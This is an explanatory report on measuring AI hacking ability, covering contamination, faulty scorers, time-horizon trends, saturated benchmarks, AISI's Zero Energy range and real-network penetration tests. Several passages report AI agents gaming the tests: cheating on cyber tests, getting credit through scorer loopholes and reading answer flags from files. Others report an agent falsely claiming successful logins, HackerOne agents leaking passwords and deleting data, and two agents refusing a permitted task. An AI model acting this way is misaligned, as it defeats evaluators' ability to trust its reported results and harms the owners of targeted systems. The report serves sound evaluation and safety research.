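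Counting only the flags that came from attacks lowered the six models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points. That rule is arguably too strict, because solving a cryptography puzzle by reasoning is a real skill. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.60, where 1 would mean no change, and on the Hack The Box collection it was about zero. The median model there had recovered 87 percent of the flags, so the models' scores were probably close together and small corrections could reorder them. Correlations based on only six models are also imprecise.

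The share of unsupported flags varied more between collections than between models. They made up 8.6 percent of the total on a small collection called CTFTiny and 31 percent on Cybench. The team tried to detect them with a simple keyword search of the commands, but it picked out 28 percent of genuine solves and 29 percent of unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. Reviewers have to read the whole log because the same command can be legitimate analysis in one puzzle and give away the answer in another.

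Some models also look for shortcuts more often than others. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cheating rates in AISI's cyber tests ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its cheating rate, so if testers don't catch the cheating, a less able model can outscore a more able one that cheats less.

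Unclear rules make scores harder to trust and compare. CAISI discovered that it had never told models not to look up Cybench solutions online. On CVE-Bench, it had told them not to look up "any additional information", although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. A model that took the rule literally would have been at a disadvantage to one that ignored it. CAISI has since rewritten its rules and recommends marking any attempt that breaks them as a failure.

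### Faulty scoring

A scorer can also credit an attack that never happened. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such errors. Its two main requirements are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that the scorer should record a success only if the agent completed the task. When the researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, mostly outside security, seven failed the first requirement, seven failed the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks.

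They then applied it to CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped to build, and found two faults. The first was in the scoring of an attack that makes a database pause and uses the delay to learn whether a guess was right. The scorer only looked for the pause command in the database's records, so an agent could pass by including the command anywhere, even if it never ran. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The second was in the scoring of an attack that tricks the target into contacting a forbidden server. Agents could get credit by contacting the server themselves. The team became suspicious because agents passed this test every time. Success rates fell by 10 points after the repair.

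A drop of 32.5 points is larger than any overall score in the original CVE-Bench paper, so it must come from different runs, and nobody should subtract it from the published scores. But it casts doubt on later scores. According to *CyberEvolver*, version 2.0 introduced the repairs, and version 2.1 then replaced one of the eight goals. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on version 1.0, but on only 34 of the 40 tasks. The missing tasks can't explain much of the rise from 13 percent, since the model would still have scored about 77 percent if it had failed all six. The scoring faults might explain more, but outsiders can't tell without the logs.

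The checklist can miss problems. Cybench passed every item on task design and scoring, and Zhu and colleagues found no way for agents to reach the answers. But CAISI later found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read, and in the flag-tracing study, unsupported flags made up a larger share of the total on Cybench than on the other three collections. Inspecting a benchmark's design is useful, but evaluators also need to read what agents do during the tasks.

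### What a report has to state

If two reports match on everything that can shift a score, the remaining difference probably comes from the models. If they differ on even one such point, readers need to know about it before they can judge how much it matters. A report should therefore give at least:

- the benchmark's version, the tasks run, and any changes to the tasks or the scoring
- the exact model, its settings, the dates of the runs, whether safeguards were on, and how refusals counted
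- the scaffold, including prompts, tools, command format, hints and internet access
- the limit on each attempt in tokens, money or time, and how many attempts reached it
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is an average or pass@k
- the result for each task, an interval for the total, and how the testers chose the tasks
- whether solutions were public before the model's training data ended, and who checked the logs for shortcuts

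Missing details of this kind are easy to overlook. CAISI ran a well-known programming benchmark with internet access and learned only from other testers' published logs that they had run it without. It recommends sharing logs, or at least the settings and the method of review if the logs must stay private.

No settled international standard exists to enforce such a list. NAAIMES (2026) left agent tests outside the scope of its guidance because they raise extra questions about scaffolds and test environments, though it considers much of the guidance relevant to them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), offers principles for every kind of evaluator and notes that companies, governments and independent researchers currently disclose different things.

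One sentence can give much of the information readers need to interpret a score. For example, AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's own narrow set. This leaves out an uncertainty interval and a description of the scaffold, but readers can tell which other scores they should not compare it with.

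## What does repeated testing show about progress, and what happens when a benchmark is solved?

Testers can give a fixed set of tasks to each new model as it comes out, and the scores then form a record of how quickly models are improving. The best-known record for hacking comes from Cybench, the set of 40 competition puzzles. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best score rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25 percent in late 2024, and the sharp rise came in the second half of 2025. (The Cybench paper appeared in August 2024, so the first date must be when the model came out, not when anyone tested it.)

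In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every puzzle it was given, on all ten attempts. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles because of limits in its test infrastructure, but even if the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5 percent. In about two years, the best models had gone from solving four of the 40 puzzles to practically all of them.

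The scores are not strictly comparable. Irregular's graph combines results from different developers, some of which cover only a subset of the puzzles. Some of the older scores are also lower than first reported because they were corrected for contamination. Anthropic's figures for older models changed too, after it found that its grader had rejected correct answers. These problems could shift a score by several points, but they can hardly explain most of a 70-point rise.

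Contamination, which tends to favour newer models, is a more serious alternative explanation. It probably isn't the main one, because scores on private tests rose at the same time. Irregular does not publish the designs of its Atomic Tasks challenges. On the hardest of these, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late autumn. Irregular credits better scaffolds and tools as well as better models, so both records show the progress of whole agents.

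A fixed test can also show how far one group of models trails another. In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June, with older models whose makers keep the parameters private. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on AISI's short tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on its cyber ranges. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

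### Progress in human working time

It is hard to tell from a rise from 10 to 82 percent how much harder the newly solved tasks are. METR developed a method that expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, and several groups have applied it to hacking. The testers measure or estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* takes the curve from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to analyse exams:

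P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. METR replaced β with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete the task. When θ equals β, the model has a 50 percent chance of success, and the human time for a task of that difficulty is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task's length doubles, and its odds are 1 to 1, or 50 percent, on tasks that take a human an hour. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80 percent, on 15-minute tasks. The model's 50 percent time horizon is an hour and its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes, so a time horizon means little unless the testers also state the success rate.

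To estimate the trend, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024 and at 80 percent reliability. The horizon almost triples in a year at the earlier rate and grows almost sixfold at the later one.

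Other groups have found similar rates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate, based on five benchmarks, of a doubling time of about five months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 in a study involving ten professional security experts. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software engineering has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

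The groups agree much less about the horizons themselves. Peters put the 50 percent horizon of the best models in June 2025 at six minutes. Lyptus put it at about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. If both figures were on the same scale, the horizon would have grown thirtyfold in eight months, doubling about every seven weeks, far faster than either estimated trend. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tasks, the human times and the testing conditions. Peters, for instance, gave each model a single attempt, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens. Growth estimates from different groups seem reasonably comparable, but joining one group's horizon to another's would give a misleading trend.

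The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it started the trend in 2019 and 5.7 months when it started in 2024. A single exponential curve evidently doesn't fit the whole period well, and a shorter doubling time may partly reflect a later start.

### Where the time estimates are weak

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The times for the long tasks are the least certain. Only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of them.

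The best models also now fail very few of the tasks. To find the length at which a model's success rate drops to 80 percent, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI can therefore say that their horizons are long but can't put a useful upper limit on them.

AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests. It says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate horizons. But the limit also changes what AISI is measuring, because a model that does the same work in fewer tokens gets a longer horizon, even if an older model could do the same tasks with more tokens. The published horizons also understate what a well-funded attacker could do with these models.

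AISI recalculated its trend leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend much on any one model. But the check didn't test the choice of tasks, and another set of long tasks could give a different doubling time.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out after the February estimate and did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. There is good evidence that horizons have been doubling in months rather than years, since several groups found this with different tasks, but weaker evidence that the doubling is speeding up.

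### When the scores reach the top

A benchmark becomes saturated as the best scores approach the maximum, and this now happens quickly. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Anthropic said in April that Cybench was no longer informative enough about leading models, and by July it was no longer among the five cyber evaluations that the company reported for a new model. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said that the company had retired CVE-Bench and its internal CTF challenges because they were saturated.

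David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that by the end of 2025 his company considered public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Its agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. "Useless" is too strong, because, as Irregular points out, a saturated benchmark can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, show that a new version has got worse, and compare smaller models. But it can't show how much better the best models are getting, so a flat line at the top of a graph isn't evidence that progress has slowed.

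Saturation can also make two unequal models look alike. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, which led some people to doubt that Mythos Preview was much of an advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that scores on many of those benchmarks were close to the maximum. Newer, less saturated benchmarks, such as ExploitGym, showed a clear gap between the two models.

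The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100 percent. Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of CyberGym's flaws were described too vaguely to be identified. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws could be turned into a working attack. If the true share is 65 percent, Mythos Preview's 157 successes out of 898 amount to 27 percent of what was possible.

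In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4 percent on a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks. If the same ceiling applies, Astra has already solved about two thirds of the solvable tasks, which leaves much less room for improvement than the raw score suggests.

### Refreshing the tasks

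Epoch AI still counted another benchmark, ExploitBench, as unsaturated in June 2026. Less than three months later, Astra scored 100 percent on it.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The agent gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix. It earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice, and completing the last step earns full credit for that flaw. OpenAI gave the models five attempts at each flaw and combined the results of those attempts. A score of 100 percent therefore means that Astra ran its own code in at least one of five attempts at every flaw.

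OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but then recalled a different flaw, disclosed later, and used it to attack the old software successfully. This solution received full credit under the scoring rule, even though it relied partly on memory.

The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 percent on this version, down from 100 percent on the original, and Sol scored 5.5 percent, down from 78.5 percent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that Astra found and used two zero-days during the test.

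The fall from 100 to 39 percent can't be taken as the amount of contamination, because the two tests differ in other ways. The new version tests only whether the agent can run its own code, and its targets include official releases of Chrome, which may be harder to attack. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not let an attacker run code at all. The 39 percent is probably an average over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than the best of five, because 39 percent of 20 is 7.8 and a count of flaws solved at least once would be a whole number.

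The new set also has only 20 tasks. If each task were simply passed or failed, a score of 39 percent would be compatible with a true rate from about 21 to 60 percent. Averaging over attempts may narrow this range somewhat.

OpenAI lists Sol's score as 5.5 percent in its main table, but explains in a footnote that this is an artefact of a 300-turn limit and that Sol scored 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's lead is therefore closer to threefold than sevenfold.

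A benchmark may not last even if the model hasn't seen its tasks before. Astra's system card was the first to include SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test with 262 tasks based on 19 privately written programs. OpenAI describes the test as free of contamination. Astra solved 88 percent of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2 percent within four, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

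### FrontierCyber

The other response to saturation is to build harder tests, often from software that people use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model gets 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working attack. Anthropic ran 250 attempts, five for each group. These covered far less variety than their number suggests, because nearly every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, whichever group it started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It used four different bugs across both versions of the test.

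Irregular's FrontierCyber is more ambitious because it uses current, off-the-shelf products, including databases, browsers, routers and physical phones, though some challenges use older versions with known flaws. Nobody plants a flaw in the products or tells the model where to look. Each challenge sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and a starting position, including the model's access, tools and budget. The model can take any route, and it proves success by recovering a hidden string that it can reach only by achieving the goal.

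Irregular also sets traps that reveal partial progress. On one phone, it installed an app with a distinctive name that a web browser can't legitimately see. If a model working through the browser mentions the name, it has almost certainly got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the goal.

Since nobody planted the flaws, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or whether it has a solution. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, and how much access the model starts with. It sorts the challenges into four bands and checks the predictions afterwards against what models managed to do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results for two models on the same snapshot:

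| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Sol's success rate was three percentage points higher on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The difference is probably chance, because the totals imply that the Easy band has only a few dozen challenges, so Sol's 14 percent there is a handful of solves. But if the bands matched what models find difficult, Sol's success rate should have fallen steeply from Easy to Hard. It didn't fall, so the predicted difficulty of a challenge was almost no help in telling whether Sol would solve it.

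The difficulty labels predicted Astra's results better. It solved about twice as many of the Easy challenges as the Medium ones, but it also did better on Hard than on Medium. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Irregular's criteria reflect what makes an attack hard for people, as with 3CB's password search. Another is that an "Easy" product may contain no usable flaw, while a "Hard" one may have a serious flaw that everyone has missed.

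Astra and Sol both solved none of the seven Elite challenges, which is also limited evidence. If those challenges were no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, it would have had about a 3 percent chance of failing all seven, so they probably are harder. Sol would have had a 27 percent chance, so its result is only very weak evidence that they are harder.

Irregular recommends judging a model's ability from the whole suite rather than from single challenges. The difficulty bands don't yet support a claim that a model "can solve Hard challenges but not Elite ones". The most convincing result in the table is the comparison of 86 solves with 34, which doesn't depend on the bands.

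### The same model with two scores

On the shared snapshot of FrontierCyber, Astra's success rate was about two and a half times Sol's. An earlier report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, says that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10 percent. Comparing that figure with Astra's 38 percent would make the increase look almost fourfold.

Sol scored higher in the later report, possibly because the 29 or more challenges that Irregular added were easier, because newly published flaws made old challenges easier, or because Irregular used a better scaffold. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

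Comparing results across the two reports can even put the models in the wrong order. In the earlier report, Sol solved all 22 medium and hard Atomic challenges at least once and averaged 56 percent on those about evading detection. In the later one, Astra solved 20 of 22 and averaged 52 percent on evasion, so it looks worse. But when Irregular tested both models for the later report, Sol averaged 51 percent on evasion and trailed Astra in the other two categories.

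A model's name can also refer to more than one version. Epoch AI found that some of the confusion about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing two versions of it. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. A later version of the model also finished Cooling Tower, the AISI range that an earlier version had failed to finish, in three of ten attempts.

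### Carrying a trend from one test to the next

When testers replace a benchmark, they need to know how scores on the new one relate to scores on the old one. The simplest method is to run an older model on both, as OpenAI did with Sol.

Sol scored 78.5 percent on the original ExploitBench, which is odds of about 3.7 to 1, and 11.5 percent on the refreshed version, which is odds of about 0.13 to 1, or 28 times lower. Astra scored 39 percent on the refreshed version, which is odds of 0.64 to 1. If the refresh lowered Astra's odds by the same factor, its odds on the original would be about 18 to 1, or a score of about 95 percent. Astra's perfect score on the original is only a little higher than this rough estimate, so most of the drop probably comes from things that affected both models, such as harder tasks, stricter scoring, or contamination that had helped them equally.

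This calculation assumes that the two tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, and it treats ExploitBench's partial credit as a success rate. The time-horizon formula gives each test a difficulty and a sharpness, and results from one older model aren't enough to estimate both. Testers need several models that score well above zero and well below 100 percent on each test. They therefore have to start running the new test before the old one saturates, and keep testing older models that no longer interest them.

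Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, including Cybench, ExploitGym and AISI's CTF challenges, into a single scale. On this scale, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. No single benchmark could have shown this, because the older ones had saturated and the newer ones had no results for most of the older models.

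A combined index has the limitations of the benchmarks it includes. Some of the fifteen benchmarks count a single attempt and others the best of eight or more, and Epoch AI had to estimate the maximum score for two of them. Most of them measure how well models build exploits, so the index shows much less about how well they find flaws. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that measured how well models find flaws in source code. When a trend spans several tests, the ability being measured can also change gradually. If testers replace puzzles with browser exploits, a rising line shows that models improved at whatever was being tested at the time, which may not have been a single ability.

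### When the new test is private

Many replacements for saturated public benchmarks are private. Irregular publishes its methods and overall results but not its challenges, and OpenAI built the refreshed ExploitBench for its own use. In July 2026, Axios reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models.

Contamination is not the only reason for secrecy. FrontierCyber's successful runs describe attacks on products that the makers may not have repaired yet.

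But outsiders can't correct mistakes in a private benchmark. Researchers found the scoring faults in CVE-Bench because they could inspect its code. A similar fault in a private benchmark could go unnoticed for years. Epoch AI had to read some of AISI's scores off published graphs, and it had to ask Irregular whether different companies' results on CyScenarioBench were comparable.

It is also harder to compare companies. OpenAI's table gives scores on the refreshed ExploitBench for Astra and Sol but not for competitors' models, so readers can't tell whether Astra is ahead of them on recent flaws. OpenAI also built the test, chose the flaws, set the turn limit and ran its own models. Nobody outside the company can check the result. That doesn't mean it's wrong, and OpenAI itself volunteered the doubts about its perfect score.

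Irregular could avoid some of this loss by giving every challenge a permanent, anonymous number and publishing the results by number, without revealing any product or flaw. Readers could then see which of the 197 earlier challenges were still among the 226, and whether Sol's 15 extra solves came from old or new challenges.

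## Do the targets in these tests resemble real ones?

Even a fresh, carefully scored benchmark may have targets that look nothing like a real company's network, which is the first thing sceptics object to. Most targets are small and have nobody defending them, and the testers have usually planted the flaws or at least know where they are.

David Slater, whose company Armadin had dismissed public benchmarks by the end of 2025, told Axios in July 2026 that testers were measuring "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". He thought they were still very far from finding out whether a model could, "in a real environment, do something dangerous". He wants tests to use systems that resemble working company networks, and to record how quickly a model gets past security controls and how much effort or money the attack takes. Slater has a commercial interest in this view, because Armadin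 sells continuous AI red-teaming and customers who trust public benchmarks have less reason to buy it.

RAND, a non-profit, reached a similar conclusion from an experiment. It first gave people, ranging from novices to technical users with some background in security, eight hours to attempt a set of CTF challenges with the leading chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

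RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its operators used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. The times may be slightly too short, because a target was not properly reset and one model used progress that a different model had made on it.

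RAND's researchers concluded that CTF challenges were close to saturation and that ranges made of passive, vulnerable machines might soon be too. They want tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

Neither RAND nor Slater thinks the models are harmless. RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can use them against many unpatched systems, if not now then very soon. An easy target is a fairly realistic stand-in for an organisation that neither patches its software nor monitors its network. The objection is that success against such a target is very weak evidence that the models could hack an organisation that does both.

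### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI has made its ranges harder in steps, so they are a good way to test the objection. The Last Ones is at the easy end. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a "small, weakly defended company network". Claude Mythos Preview first completed it in April 2026. A later version of the model doubled its success rate to six in ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed three in ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The attack is long, but AISI had laid out the route in advance, so these agents were finding planted flaws.

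AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network that had been through a security design review.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network that the American security firm SpecterOps helped to build. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company manages its Windows accounts and computers in three separate groups, for corporate work, administration and research. Its administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines.

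Each agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it. It had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research group's main administrator, as proof that it could take control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the agents this goal and no other guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
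| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The headlines *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) gave a much shorter time than the median, presumably that of the fastest run.

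GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which by the Wilson formula is compatible with a true success rate of 76 to 100 percent. It can therefore get through this network reliably. But all the runs used the same network, so we can't estimate from them how many other companies' networks it could get through.

As with FrontierCyber, nobody could be sure in advance that a solution existed, so if AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the failures would have been hard to interpret. Because the Astra models succeeded, AISI could conclude that Sol had missed an existing solution.

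The agents' behaviour also suggests that they can do more than follow a trail. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

Shanklin reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", but the success rate went from zero to 100 percent between one OpenAI model and its successor. The two models that succeeded can still be compared on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about two fifths as much. These measures are close to what Slater asked for, and testers could report them for any range that the best models always complete.

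### How realistic was Zero Energy?

The most awkward caveat is that a router misconfiguration let the agents reach protected internal machines directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing ones as AISI had intended. Because they skipped that stage, the result doesn't show that they could have got in from outside if the router had been configured correctly. The flaw was accidental, though, and real networks have plenty of configuration mistakes.

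AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, shields login secrets from theft. Attackers often use stolen login secrets to move through a network, so turning it off may have removed a real obstacle. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, and the median GPT-6 Astra run lasted nearly two days. A competent team would have had a long time to notice something and cut the agent off, but the test can't show whether a team would have done so.

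Zero Energy differs from a real company in other ways, some of which may have made the attack easier and others harder. It is small and runs entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. It also has no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in a working network. This probably made the attack harder, because careless users and neglected machines are some of the easiest ways in.

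AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get them to do. But AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved the results. AISI has so far published Zero Energy scores only for OpenAI's models.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the same model got through AISI's hardened network every time. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's FrontierCyber tests individual products, such as phones and browsers, while an attacker on a network can try many products and the connections between them. AISI had also left some standard protections off.

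Constantin reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience. Its advice seems right despite the caveats. Zero Energy was less protected than the best corporate networks, but it had specialist designers and an expert review, which most organisations' networks have never had.

### A live university network

The most direct way to answer the complaints about small targets and planted flaws is to attack a real network with its owner's permission, which is what companies hire penetration testers to do. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents attack the computer science networks of a large American university, which contain about 8,000 machines. Every tester and agent had a student-level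 account and the same kind of computer to attack from. The networks had no planted flaws, and nobody knew how many real ones they contained.

The team also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other copies of a model, as many as eight at once in these trials. A separate step checks each finding before submission. One version ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

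Because the total number of flaws was unknown, the researchers couldn't score participants by the percentage they found. They instead gave each finding points for severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, and added points for technical difficulty. A participant who exploited a flaw earned D + E difficulty points, where D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E the difficulty of exploiting it. One who only confirmed that the flaw was there earned D − 0.2E, so, oddly, confirming a flaw earned fewer points the harder it was to exploit.

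| Participant | Total score | Valid findings | Professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 100% | 9 of the other 9 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | 82% | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 55% | 5 of 10 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | 57% | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 57% | None |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | 80% | None |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. The mixed version would also have come second on severity points alone, and third on difficulty points alone or on the number of valid findings. (Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task, although ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same underlying models, and one got stuck in reconnaissance.)

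Lin and colleagues contrast $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version, which ran on GPT-5, beat only half of the professionals, and almost half of its submissions were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents the whole time.

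The study also supports sceptics who doubt that benchmark scores carry over to a real network. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6 percent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in CyAgent, the scaffold that came with the benchmark, apparently a difference of one puzzle out of 37. On the university network, the same model scored almost three times as many points in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Someone choosing between the scaffolds by their Cybench scores would not have expected this gap.

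Lin and colleagues' explanation is that ARTEMIS helps a model to plan and keep going but doesn't add any security knowledge. A puzzle on a single machine hardly requires that planning and persistence. ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted, while CyAgent declared itself finished in just under two hours and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in under 20 minutes. Some of the gap may still be luck, since the samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

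ARTEMIS also made mistakes that most benchmarks wouldn't reveal. It sometimes reported that it had logged in when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. It also missed a critical flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, which required working through a graphical interface. But its reliance on text helped it break into an old server that no human managed to attack, because modern browsers wouldn't open the server's page.

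The team then picked four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it hints of varying strength. It found each flaw with some level of hint. Apparently, ARTEMIS could exploit these flaws but could not locate them unaided. Many benchmarks give the agent a description of the flaw, so they would not reveal this weakness at all.

The professionals actively worked for at most ten hours, while a normal engagement lasts one or two weeks. The winner had also done a good deal of reconnaissance before the official start, so the gap between first and second place may not mean much. The models date from 2025 and are now several generations old, so the comparison has probably shifted in the agents' favour. Nobody can confirm this by repeating the test, because the university repaired the flaws before publication.

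The study used a real network with real flaws and defences, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked.

### Stealth and active defence

None of these tests penalised an agent for being noticed. A real intruder who sets off alarms may lose access within minutes, so an agent that does very well in a cyber range by trying everything could do badly against a company with a good security team.

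Dawson and Wood (2026) built the 14 tasks in *StealthBench* from 11 incidents in which AI agents were looking for flaws in companies' systems through HackerOne, a platform that runs reward programmes for such work. The agents found real flaws but were careless, for example by leaking a password they had discovered or deleting data to prove that they had access. Each task has a discreet solution and a reckless one.

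Eight models attempted each task five times, for 560 runs in all. Three language models read the full log of each run and voted on whether the agent had been discreet. The main measure was the safe success rate, the share of valid runs in which the agent both completed the task and passed this vote, and no model scored above 54 percent.

That figure combines two kinds of failure. A model could score 54 percent by completing about half of the tasks, all discreetly, or by completing every task but being reckless in nearly half. Dawson and Wood therefore also report a reckless solve rate, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded but failed the vote. Adding the two rates gives the ordinary success rate used in other benchmarks.

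The researchers deliberately didn't ask the agents to be discreet, to see what they do by default. An attacker presumably would ask, so the 54 percent isn't a limit on how stealthy these models can be. No defender tried to catch the agents either, so a run counted as "discreet" if at least two of three language models judged it so, and no human experts have checked those verdicts. The definition of stealth is also broad enough to cover leaving internal notes in a report, which matters to a paying client but hardly matters to an attacker.

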